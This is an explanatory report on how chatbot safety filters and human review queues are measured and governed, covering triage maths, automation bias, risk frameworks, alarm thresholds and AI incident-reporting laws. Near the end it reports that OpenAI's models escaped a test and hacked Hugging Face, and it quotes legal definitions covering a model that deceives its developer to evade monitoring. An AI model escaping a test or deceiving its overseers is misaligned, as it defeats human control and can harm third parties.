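A small rise in false positives can delay urgent cases. Suppose a service handles 81,000 acceptable messages an hour and its filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, or 81. It also correctly flags nine dangerous ones, so 90 cases an hour reach the single-server queue. If the false positive rate rises to 0.111 percent, the filter sends nine more harmless cases an hour. The nine dangerous cases now take an average of an hour to get through review instead of six minutes. An engineer who looked only at the filter's error rate might well dismiss the change as noise.

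If cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the average wait keeps growing. If reviewers can handle 100 cases an hour and 105 arrive, the backlog grows by 120 cases a day, and after ten days a new case has about twelve hours of work ahead of it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at the company that cannot keep up with disturbing content. A company with such a backlog can hire more reviewers, make the filter more precise or raise the filter's threshold. Raising the threshold is the cheapest option and shortens the queue at once, but it may discard real violations. A sudden improvement in latency is therefore worth checking against the number of cases sent for review.

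Large moderation systems are too complicated for these formulas to predict their waits accurately. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its human review. Facebook sorts jobs into queues by attributes such as violation type and market, and its routing is more complex than a call centre's. Reviewers can be idle in one language while cases pile up in another, so a company can have enough staff in total and still leave some users waiting for days.

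### Triage

Reviewers don't have to take cases in the order they arrive. In the queue with 99 arrivals an hour, suppose the nine dangerous cases go to the front as soon as the server finishes its current case. Their average time in the system falls from an hour to about 75 seconds, while the average for the other 90 rises from 60 minutes to 66. The change is well worthwhile, but the average over all 99 cases is still exactly one hour. A company that publishes only its overall average would therefore look the same whether or not it triaged cases. Latency figures are much more informative when companies break them down by severity.

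Triage works only if a person or, more often, another classifier can recognise the urgent cases. A dangerous case that the classifier ranks as routine waits slightly longer than it would have without triage. Labelling too many cases urgent also makes triage less useful. If 90 of the 99 cases go to the front, they take an average of 6.5 minutes, and the dangerous ones among them lose most of their advantage.

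Review time matters as well as severity, because a quick case delays the others less. A classic scheduling rule, the *cμ rule*, ranks cases by the harm an hour's delay would cause divided by the time the review will take. Suppose one case causes ten units of harm per hour of delay and takes 30 minutes to review, while another causes six and takes six minutes. Reviewing the short case first makes the long one wait six minutes, which causes one unit of harm. Reviewing the long case first makes the short one wait 30 minutes, which causes three units. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a similar system at Meta, which ranks posts in each queue by predicted views, predicted severity and review time.

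The harm from delay can also change while a case waits. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) links the harm from leaving a harmful post unreviewed to the views it attracts, which are uncertain and don't grow steadily, and develops a ranking method that accounts for this. A private chat has no such view count. The harm from delay depends mostly on what one user does next, which is much harder to predict than a post's popularity.

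### OpenAI's review of violent content

*Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, describes how automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When they flag an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI sensibly includes this step because automated systems may pick up a warning sign without fully capturing intent or nuance.

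A reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a lower priority, escalate it for more detailed human review, or decide that the user broke the rules. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access "immediately". It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal.

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases further when they show signs of serious real-world harm, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It applies its criteria flexibly because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

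This is a form of triage, and it makes sense to spend more time on the cases where a mistake would be worst. The most dangerous cases therefore pass through the most stages, but OpenAI's post gives no times for any stage. "Immediately" describes only the gap between a decision and the ban, which is probably the shortest part of the process. A case could wait a week for its first review and still meet that standard.

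OpenAI is more specific about self-harm. When it launched parental controls in September 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts to parents were expected to arrive hours after a flag. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify in a crisis. A trained person reviews every notification before it goes out. By May 2026, OpenAI aimed to complete this review in less than an hour, but it did not say how often it meets that target.

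### Fast decisions and good decisions

Reviewers can shorten a queue by giving each case less thought, so latency should be reported with a measure of review quality. Companies often use the share of decisions they overturn on appeal. But appeals come from people the company has acted against, and nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a threat. A team that cleared its backlog by dismissing every doubtful case would have a shorter latency and fewer overturned decisions. To detect this, a second reviewer has to recheck a random sample of dismissed cases.

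Overturn rates also depend on procedure. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms. More than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against the platforms, but Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that this figure includes cases the user won because the platform never sent it the content. Those cases show that platforms cooperated poorly, but not whether their original decisions were right.

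Companies can test consistency by having two people decide the same case without seeing each other's answer. If agreement falls when reviewers have less time per case, they are probably rushing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight into a checklist, which includes whether more than one person oversees each case. But second reviews take up time from the same staff. In the single-server queue with 90 arrivals an hour, rereading one case in ten adds nine reviews an hour and raises the average time from six minutes to an hour, unless the company hires more people or lets the rereading wait. More reviewers also don't guarantee a better answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about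 the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and that the company decided against it.

#### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. For a few events, the aid gave no prompt even though the instruments showed the problem. Volunteers without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these events, compared with 59 percent for those with it. Some volunteers with the aid also followed its wrong advice when the other instruments contradicted it.

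*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar results in other fields. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In another experiment, seeing a risk score before making a decision did not make participants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

A label such as "high risk" or "probably fiction" beside a chat may influence a reviewer in the same way. One safeguard is to hide the label until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. This makes each review a little slower, so a company that rewards its staff only for speed has a reason to skip this step.

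#### Attention when violations are rare

Even a reviewer who ignores the machine's opinion may stop noticing violations if nearly every case is harmless. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, describes the best-known experiment on this effect. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner, often in less time than it normally took to find one, so a latency dashboard would have shown an improvement even though they were missing more tools.

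In the earlier example of a service with little misuse, the filter had a precision of 8 percent, so about one in twelve cases sent to reviewers was a real violation. That is close to the experiment's 10 percent condition. If reviewers also missed 16 percent of the violations sent to them, a filter with 90 percent recall and its reviewers would together catch only about 76 percent of all violations. False positives would then both lengthen the queue and make reviewers less attentive.

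Reading a chat is different from searching an image, and paid reviewers have training that volunteers lack, so the 16 percent is only a rough guide. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on overseeing AI uses controlled studies of artificial tasks. A company therefore has to measure its own reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human approval steps as safeguards whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

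The simplest such test is to add known violations to the live queue without telling reviewers which cases are planted. If reviewers miss 30 of 200, their miss rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 20 percent. The planted cases need to be as subtle as real ones, or the test will underestimate the miss rate. They add to the reviewers' workload, but they also make violations more common in the queue, which may help reviewers stay alert.

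### When review can still prevent harm

Whether a review comes in time depends on how quickly the harm would happen.

| Situation | What a later review can still do |
|---|---|
| A filter has blocked a dangerous answer | Restore access for a user it blocked wrongly, or find a wider pattern of misuse |
| The model has given dangerous instructions | Stop further help and possibly alert the police, but not take the instructions back |
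| A user is planning violence over several days | Prevent the attack, if the police also have time to act |
| A user is in a suicidal crisis | Bring help within the hour, while an alert the next day may be too late |
| A chatbot has been feeding a user's delusions for weeks | Cut the episode short, even if the review takes days |

A shorter latency prevents more harm only if it lets the company act in time on more cases. Suppose a company flags ten dangerous cases in a month, of which five would lead to harm six hours after being flagged and five would lead to harm after five days. A process that takes two days from flag to action can help only with the slower five. Cutting it to one day would halve the latency without reaching any more cases, while cutting it to five hours would reach all ten. Brooks's episode, by contrast, lasted a month, so a two-day review could have spared him most of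 it if it had started early on.

For the fastest harms, a company can act before anyone reviews the case. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, and that repeated endings could lead to a temporary pause of the account. This removes the wait for a reviewer, but every false positive interrupts a user. Trusted Contact is more careful because it reserves human review for the more intrusive step. ChatGPT immediately encourages the user to reach out to the chosen person, which does little harm if the filter is wrong, and a human reviewer decides only whether OpenAI should contact that person itself.

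Counts of completed actions don't show whether they came in time. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome. The total may include referrals that prevented an attack as well as referrals of people who would never have acted. The time from the first flagged message to the referral would be more informative, as would the number of cases in which harm occurred before the referral.

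Faster review can reduce how often a harm recurs, even after it has first happened. If an account makes 40 violating requests a day that get past the filters, a two-day wait for a ban allows 80 more. A company can count these requests in the logs of banned accounts by adding up the violations between the first flag and the loss of access. Because a quick ban achieves little if the user returns within an hour, the count should include any new accounts the same person opened.

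## How do risk management frameworks turn the figures into decisions?

Suppose a company learns that its filter missed 18 of 200 known attempts at misuse last month. To act sensibly on that number, the company needs to know how many misses are normal, how many are too many, and who should respond. A risk management framework is a set of procedures for settling these questions before a bad month gives people a reason to argue about them.

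For this filter, the company might record the following:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | Users obtain working malware from the chatbot |
| Owner | The head of cybersecurity safeguards |
| Baseline | About 10 misses in 200 attempts |
| Alarm level | 15 misses in 200 attempts |
| Response | Test another 200 within three days. If misses reach 15 again, make the filter stricter until engineers find the cause |

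Companies record their risks in a *risk register*. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, explains how an organisation can use the registers for its individual systems to build a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The board can then see a filter's miss rate alongside financial and legal risks.

Naming an owner is harder when several companies are involved. A bank's chatbot may use one company's model and another's filter, and each company may assume that someone else is tracking what the filter misses. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

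### The NIST framework

The best-known American framework is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It has four functions. Govern covers policies and accountability, and Map identifies the risks of a system in its setting. Measure covers the choice and use of metrics, while Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, and these are the ones that matter most for operational metrics:

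| Outcome | What the organisation should do | For a misuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and document risks it cannot or will not measure | Track recall, and record which kinds of misuse have no test |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system's behaviour in production | Log triggers, fallbacks and coverage |
| Measure 2.6 | Show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance | Compare estimated misses with the number it has decided to accept |
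| Measure 3.3 | Let users report problems and appeal, and use what they report in its evaluations | Feed successful appeals into the false positive estimate |
| Manage 1.3 | Plan responses to high-priority risks | Decide in advance what happens at the alarm level |
| Manage 2.4 | Assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a misbehaving system | Name someone who can withdraw the model at night |
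| Manage 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan that includes appeals, incident response and change management | Retest recall after each model update |

Measure 1.1 is more demanding than it looks because a company that follows it has to write down what it isn't measuring. Readers of that list can see which known dangers the company's reassuring figures don't cover.

The framework sets no numerical thresholds, though. An organisation could tolerate one missed attempt a month or a thousand and still meet every outcome in the table. NIST omitted thresholds by design, and describes the framework as voluntary, independent of any sector and "use-case agnostic". The framework has to serve both a hospital and a games company, so it can't specify a minimum recall for either.

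NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems such as chatbots. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including help with weapons, confident false statements and privacy breaches, and suggests more than 200 actions tied to the framework's outcomes. Some of these actions apply directly to filters. The profile suggests that organisations regularly test whether users can get around their safety measures, monitor released systems for weapons and cyber risks in particular, and set minimum performance thresholds for deciding whether to release a system. The profile is more specific than the framework about what to measure, but organisations still choose their own thresholds.

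Version 1.0 is due for replacement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI in general. The draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0.

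### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, and organisations that adopt the standard can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet its requirements.

The standard requires an organisation to assess and treat its AI risks, and to consider how its systems could affect people and society. The organisation must also decide what to monitor, by what methods and how often, and when to analyse the results, and keep evidence that it did so. It must then carry out internal audits and senior management reviews. When something fails to meet a requirement, the organisation must correct it, look for the cause and check that the correction worked. An annex lists controls, such as monitoring systems in operation and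 recording event logs, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

These rules are useful for catching neglect. An auditor can ask for the minutes of the meeting at which managers discussed the filter's recall, and a company that never held one will have no minutes to show. But the auditor checks the recall against the company's own objective, so a company that aimed for 60 percent would meet the measurement requirement if it measured recall faithfully every month. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a working system for managing AI risks, but it doesn't establish that any particular model or filter is safe.

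### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the numbers that NIST and ISO leave open with a method borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first sets a *risk tolerance*, the most harm it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over some period. One example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

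The company can't measure such a probability directly, so it translates it into pairs of measurable indicators. A *risk indicator* tracks the level of a danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks or the number of attempts at misuse. A *control indicator* tracks whether a safeguard is working. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one.

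A small calculation shows how the levels depend on each other. Suppose a company decides to tolerate at most 50 successful attempts at a kind of misuse each month. Successful attempts equal all attempts multiplied by the share the filter misses, so the more people try, the better the filter has to be:

| Attempts per month (risk indicator) | Recall required (control indicator) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
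| 2,500 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Any two of the tolerance, the number of attempts and the recall determine the third, so whether a recall of 95 percent is good enough depends on the other two. If the company's best filter reaches only 98 percent and attempts exceed 2,500, it has to find another safeguard or reduce access. Campos and colleagues say a developer should pause development if it cannot meet the required level of control.

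Of the figures in earlier sections, prevalence is a risk indicator, and recall and review latency are control indicators. The trigger rate fits neither group well because it depends on both prevalence and recall. A company that used it as a risk indicator could mistake a rise caused by a better filter for an attack.

Campos and colleagues also suggest that the risk register list each risk's owner, indicators and action plan, along with the level of risk before and after safeguards. They propose that a separate executive challenge the owner's decisions, that the board oversee both, and that independent auditors check the process. This is partly because managers at each level prefer to pass good news upward, so leaders who rely on their own chain of command can systematically underestimate risk.

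The weak point is the link between the indicators and the harm. In aviation, the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and the industry has long experience of how aircraft fail. For AI, Campos and colleagues offer a fictional rule that a model scoring 60 percent on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. They acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish and suggest relying on surveys of experts, so the resulting threshold could look far more exact than the judgement behind it.

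Experience after release can correct some of these estimates, and Campos and colleagues recommend tracking real incidents through a company's logs. Tracking works for frequent, limited harms such as fraud. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses Campos and colleagues' indicators to assess companies' published safety policies, points out that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible, leaving little opportunity to learn by trial and error. A count of incidents would be a useless risk indicator for a biological weapon because it would stay at zero until the disaster.

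### Testing the assumptions of a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on tests, analysis or assumptions. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and Campos and colleagues describe a growing literature that applies them to language models.

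For the malware filter, a developer might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because no more than 1,000 people a month try to get malware from the chatbot and the filter stops 95 percent of them. The developer would add that, within a day, reviewers ban anyone who keeps trying, and that the few answers that get through give an attacker little help.

Every one of them could be true at release and false six months later. A *safety performance indicator*, in the sense used by UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and the argument needs repair. (Airlines and aviation regulators use the same term more loosely for any measure of safety, such as the rate of runway incidents.)

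An indicator can therefore signal a failure when nobody has been hurt. If attempts rise to 3,000 a month and the filter still catches 95 percent, 150 attempts succeed each month, but the company assumed 50 when it justified releasing the product. Even if it sees no incident, the company has to improve the filter, show that the extra successes do little harm, or withdraw the claim that the product is safe enough. An ordinary performance target of 95 percent would still be met and would prompt no action.

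The same figure can serve as a control indicator and as a safety performance indicator. The safety case adds a record of why the company chose 95 percent and what else depends on it. But people can attach indicators only to assumptions they have written down. If nobody stated that most attempts would be in English, no indicator will cross its threshold when attackers switch to another language.

### A worked example

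The company needs to test the claim that the filter catches 95 percent of attempts. If the service handles ten million messages a month and 1,000 of them are attempts, reviewers would have to read about two million randomly chosen messages to find 200 attempts. Instead, the company has testers write 200 new attempts each month and send them through the live filter. This measures recall on the testers' methods, so the testers need to copy real attackers' methods as closely as possible.

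If recall is still 95 percent, the testers can expect 10 misses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. An alarm at 11 misses would go off constantly by chance. Assuming that the attempts are independent, the binomial distribution gives the consequences of higher levels:

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm each month, if recall is still 95% | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm each month, if recall has fallen to 90% |
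|---|---|---|---|
| 15 misses | 7.8% | 13 months | 91% |
| 18 misses | 1.2% | 7 years | 72% |
| 20 misses | 0.3% | 31 years | 53% |

A higher alarm level causes fewer false alarms in normal months but also detects fewer real failures. If the level is set at 20 misses, a filter that lets through twice as many attempts as it should has an almost even chance of passing each month's test.

The company can do better by testing twice. If a sample has 15 or more misses, it draws a second sample of 200 and changes the filter only if that sample also reaches 15. Both samples would reach 15 by chance about once in 14 years, and the procedure would detect a fall to 90 percent in the same month 82 percent of the time. Compared with a single test that raises the alarm at 18 misses, this gives fewer false alarms and detects the fall more often. However, the company would have to run a second test about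 once a year when nothing is wrong.

The agreed response can also block harmless messages. Suppose making the filter stricter for two weeks raises its false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. At ten million messages a month, it would wrongly block about 5,000 more messages. If the company acted on every first alarm at 15 misses, a false alarm would cause those extra blocks about once a year. Failing to act on a real fall to 90 percent would let through another 50 attempts a month. Many people would accept the wrongful blocks to stop working malware, but almost nobody would accept them to stop spam.

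False alarms also add up across indicators. A company with 50 independent indicators, each with a 7.8 percent monthly chance of a false alarm, would investigate about four false alarms a month. After a year, staff may stop taking alarms seriously. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that reported problems with alert quality and thresholds, including this kind of fatigue.

#### Who bears the burden of proof?

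A month without an alarm doesn't prove the claim. If the testers find 10 misses in 200, the 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 91 to 97 percent, so the filter's recall may well be below the level the safety case assumes.

To show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 95 percent, the company could allow no more than four misses in 200. A filter with a recall of exactly 95 percent would pass that test less than 3 percent of the time, while one with a recall of 99 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. With an alarm at 15 misses, the company treats the filter as adequate until the evidence shows otherwise, whereas a limit of four requires it to show that the filter is adequate. To do that, it needs either a better filter than the claim describes or a much larger sample. Requiring proof makes sense before the release of a dangerous capability, but a monthly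 alarm with a limit of four would go off nearly every month for a filter that performed exactly as promised.

### The monitoring that bank regulators expect

Banks have used statistical models to approve loans and detect fraud for decades, so their regulators have had time to work out what monitoring should involve. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which many articles on AI governance still cite. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

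Under the new guidance, a bank checks whether each model still performs as expected when its products, customers or markets change. In *outcomes analysis*, it compares the model's output with what happened. If results stay outside the bank's thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also calls for clear responsibilities and for *effective challenge*, which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. In the malware example, a test written and graded by the engineers who built the filter would not qualify.

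The regulators apply the same principles to models that banks buy. A bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but sound practice still includes monitoring whether the product is accurate and suits its purpose. A company that rents a safety filter can likewise run its own 200 attempts without knowing how the filter works.

Banks have an advantage in outcomes analysis because they eventually learn whether a borrower repays or defaults, although they can't tell whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. A chatbot company can examine the requests its filter blocked, but it seldom learns what users did with the answers that got through. Because it has no equivalent of a default to measure, the same kind of monitoring would give it a much weaker check.

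The guidance also has limits as a precedent. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving each bank to decide how to govern them. It might still cover a conventional classifier that screens a chatbot's messages, though not the chatbot itself. But the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, so harm to a customer would count only if it also cost the bank money. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

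### Missing baselines, thresholds and correct labels

The worked example assumed a known baseline, an agreed alarm level and attempts that everyone accepted as violations. Participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues reported that organisations often lack all three. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and complained that they lacked a high-quality set of labelled cases to measure performance against. Participants were also unsure what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly, which suggests that many monitor without an agreed response.

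If a team uses the first few months of live use as the baseline, a filter that was already missing a third of attempts will count as normal. A moving baseline can hide a gradual decline. If the alarm goes off only when recall is more than three percentage points below the previous month's, recall could fall by two points every month, from 95 percent to 71 percent in a year, without setting it off.

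Naveed and colleagues recommend using past data only to set provisional thresholds, after checking that the model, data and season are comparable, and then validating them on a later period. When engineers recalibrate a threshold, they should review confirmed alerts, dismissed alerts and a sample of cases that raised no alert. A threshold that engineers keep adjusting to fit the traffic will eventually stop triggering alerts, so a lack of alerts alone doesn't show that the system is behaving correctly.

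The same review, completed in November 2026, found that the effectiveness of many monitoring approaches "remains weakly established". Few of its sources had tested monitoring in live production. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 46 of 50 sources came from outside the academic literature and 33 were tool websites. One vendor claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and another claims more than ten billion monitored outputs. Even if accurate, these figures measure how widely the tools are used, not whether they help users catch more problems.

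Organisational problems receive less attention than technical ones. Thirty sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only ten offered ways to address them. Nine reported a lack of monitoring standards, and only two offered ways to address it. Software already does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of choosing thresholds and investigating alarms. The automatic responses the review found were mainly blocking bad output and retraining the model. A company can therefore buy a dashboard fairly easily, but it will have to work out for itself who is responsible, what level should trigger an alarm and most of the response.

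### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Participants in the NIST workshops called it a major obstacle to monitoring, even in organisations that have balanced their incentives carefully.

Suppose the malware team's bonuses depend on staying below 15 misses. After a month with 18, someone might argue that four of them were really requests for harmless administration scripts and should never have been in the test. Removing them would leave 14 misses in 196 attempts, too few to trigger the alarm. The argument might be correct, but nobody has the same reason to go through the 182 attempts that the filter caught and remove the ones that didn't belong. Over several months, the testers might also learn to write more obvious attempts, or engineers might train the filter on last month's test. Either would raise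 recall on the test without improving recall on real attacks.

Teams can make the test harder to game by fixing the labels before running the filter, giving the test to people who don't report to the filter's owner, and replacing the attempts regularly. Pairing indicators also helps. A team can reach almost any recall by blocking more, but measuring the false positive rate on the same traffic will expose the damage. These precautions don't remove the incentive to game the metrics, and a determined team can still game two at once with more effort.

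Participants also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. It may explain much of the attention paid to trigger rates, which are far easier to collect than a count of misses.

### Common metrics or local ones?

Several workshop participants wanted common standards for monitoring. One called for standardisation across AI providers, and another complained that every use had its own logic for generating metrics, which made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. One paper in Rao and colleagues' review warns that performance figures can mislead when metrics aren't standardised. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 are an example, because the company changed the unit it used between June and September.

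Other papers in the review argue that the right oversight varies with context and that the same measure can work well in one sector and badly in another. On a chatbot for people in crisis, most conversations may mention suicide, so a trigger rate that would alarm the makers of a homework helper could be normal. The bank regulators similarly warn that practices suited to one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks.

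The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because most of the case for common metrics concerns definitions and most of the reply concerns thresholds. The crisis service and the homework helper could both report recall, say how they found the violations, and publish the sample size, while setting quite different alarm levels. Even with a common formula for recall, though, two companies with different rules about what counts as a violation could report figures that are not comparable.

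## Which figures must be reported, and can outsiders check them?

Lawmakers could make companies' figures comparable by prescribing how to count, but they have mostly not done so for chatbots. The main AI rules in the EU, California and New York require companies to report serious incidents to an authority and to document how they manage risk. As of December 2026, none of these rules requires a company to publish the trigger rate, false positive rate or review latency of a chatbot's filters. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered nearly all the figures they have released about their filters.

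### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents. These systems include tools for sorting job applicants and products such as medical devices, but not normally general chatbots. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which they can meet by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code. It is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways.

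California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The legal texts are available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Together with the EU code, they set these deadlines:

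| Rules | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (start date disputed) | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware |
| | A death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |
| EU code, most capable general-purpose models | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
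| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware |
| | A death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days after becoming aware |
| California SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
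| | Any other critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer knows of it or has good reason to believe it occurred |

Every deadline in the table starts only when the company learns something. If a Californian developer takes 60 days to notice an incident, it can report on day 75 and still be on time. A company with poor monitoring also notices fewer incidents and files fewer reports, so it may look safer than a more careful competitor. New York allows a little less delay because its 72 hours also run from when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer can't wait for an internal inquiry to reach a formal conclusion.

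Article 73 of the EU Act allows faster reporting by letting a provider file an incomplete report first and complete it later. It also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This matters for filters because engineers will naturally want to retrain a filter immediately after a serious miss, and afterwards nobody can test the version that failed unless someone kept a copy.

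The American deadlines cover few of the harms that chatbot filters look for. California and New York define a *critical safety incident* in the same way, with four variants:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
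- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A suicide after months of chatbot conversations would almost certainly fall outside all four, as would a fraud that cost a family its savings.

Even a major failure can fall outside the definition. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. A hack that injures nobody can meet the definition only through its catastrophe or deception variants. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked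 the state to strengthen it after the hack.

### Duties to monitor and duties to publish

A law can require a company to measure something without requiring it to report the result. Most of the information companies produce under these rules goes to an authority or stays inside the company.

| Rules | Duty to monitor | What goes to an authority | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, under a written plan | Serious incidents | No operational metrics |
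| EU code | Yes, after release as well as before | A safety report on each model, and serious incidents | Summaries, where publishing them is necessary to reduce risk |
| California SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's own framework provides for it | Critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The framework, and a report with each new model |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement about the company | As in California |

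The EU's monitoring duty is the strictest as written, but its start date is unclear. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, that postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment to the start dates doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, which contain the duties to monitor and to report incidents. The European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 when it issued draft guidance and a reporting template in *AI Act* (2025).

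Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads incident reporting as postponed along with everything else. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, however, lists both duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. The bank's reading is more convincing because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, and it would be odd to require reports on a class of systems that doesn't yet exist in law. But the text is unclear, and a maker of AI medical devices would be unwise to wait. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, is not due until 2 September 2027.

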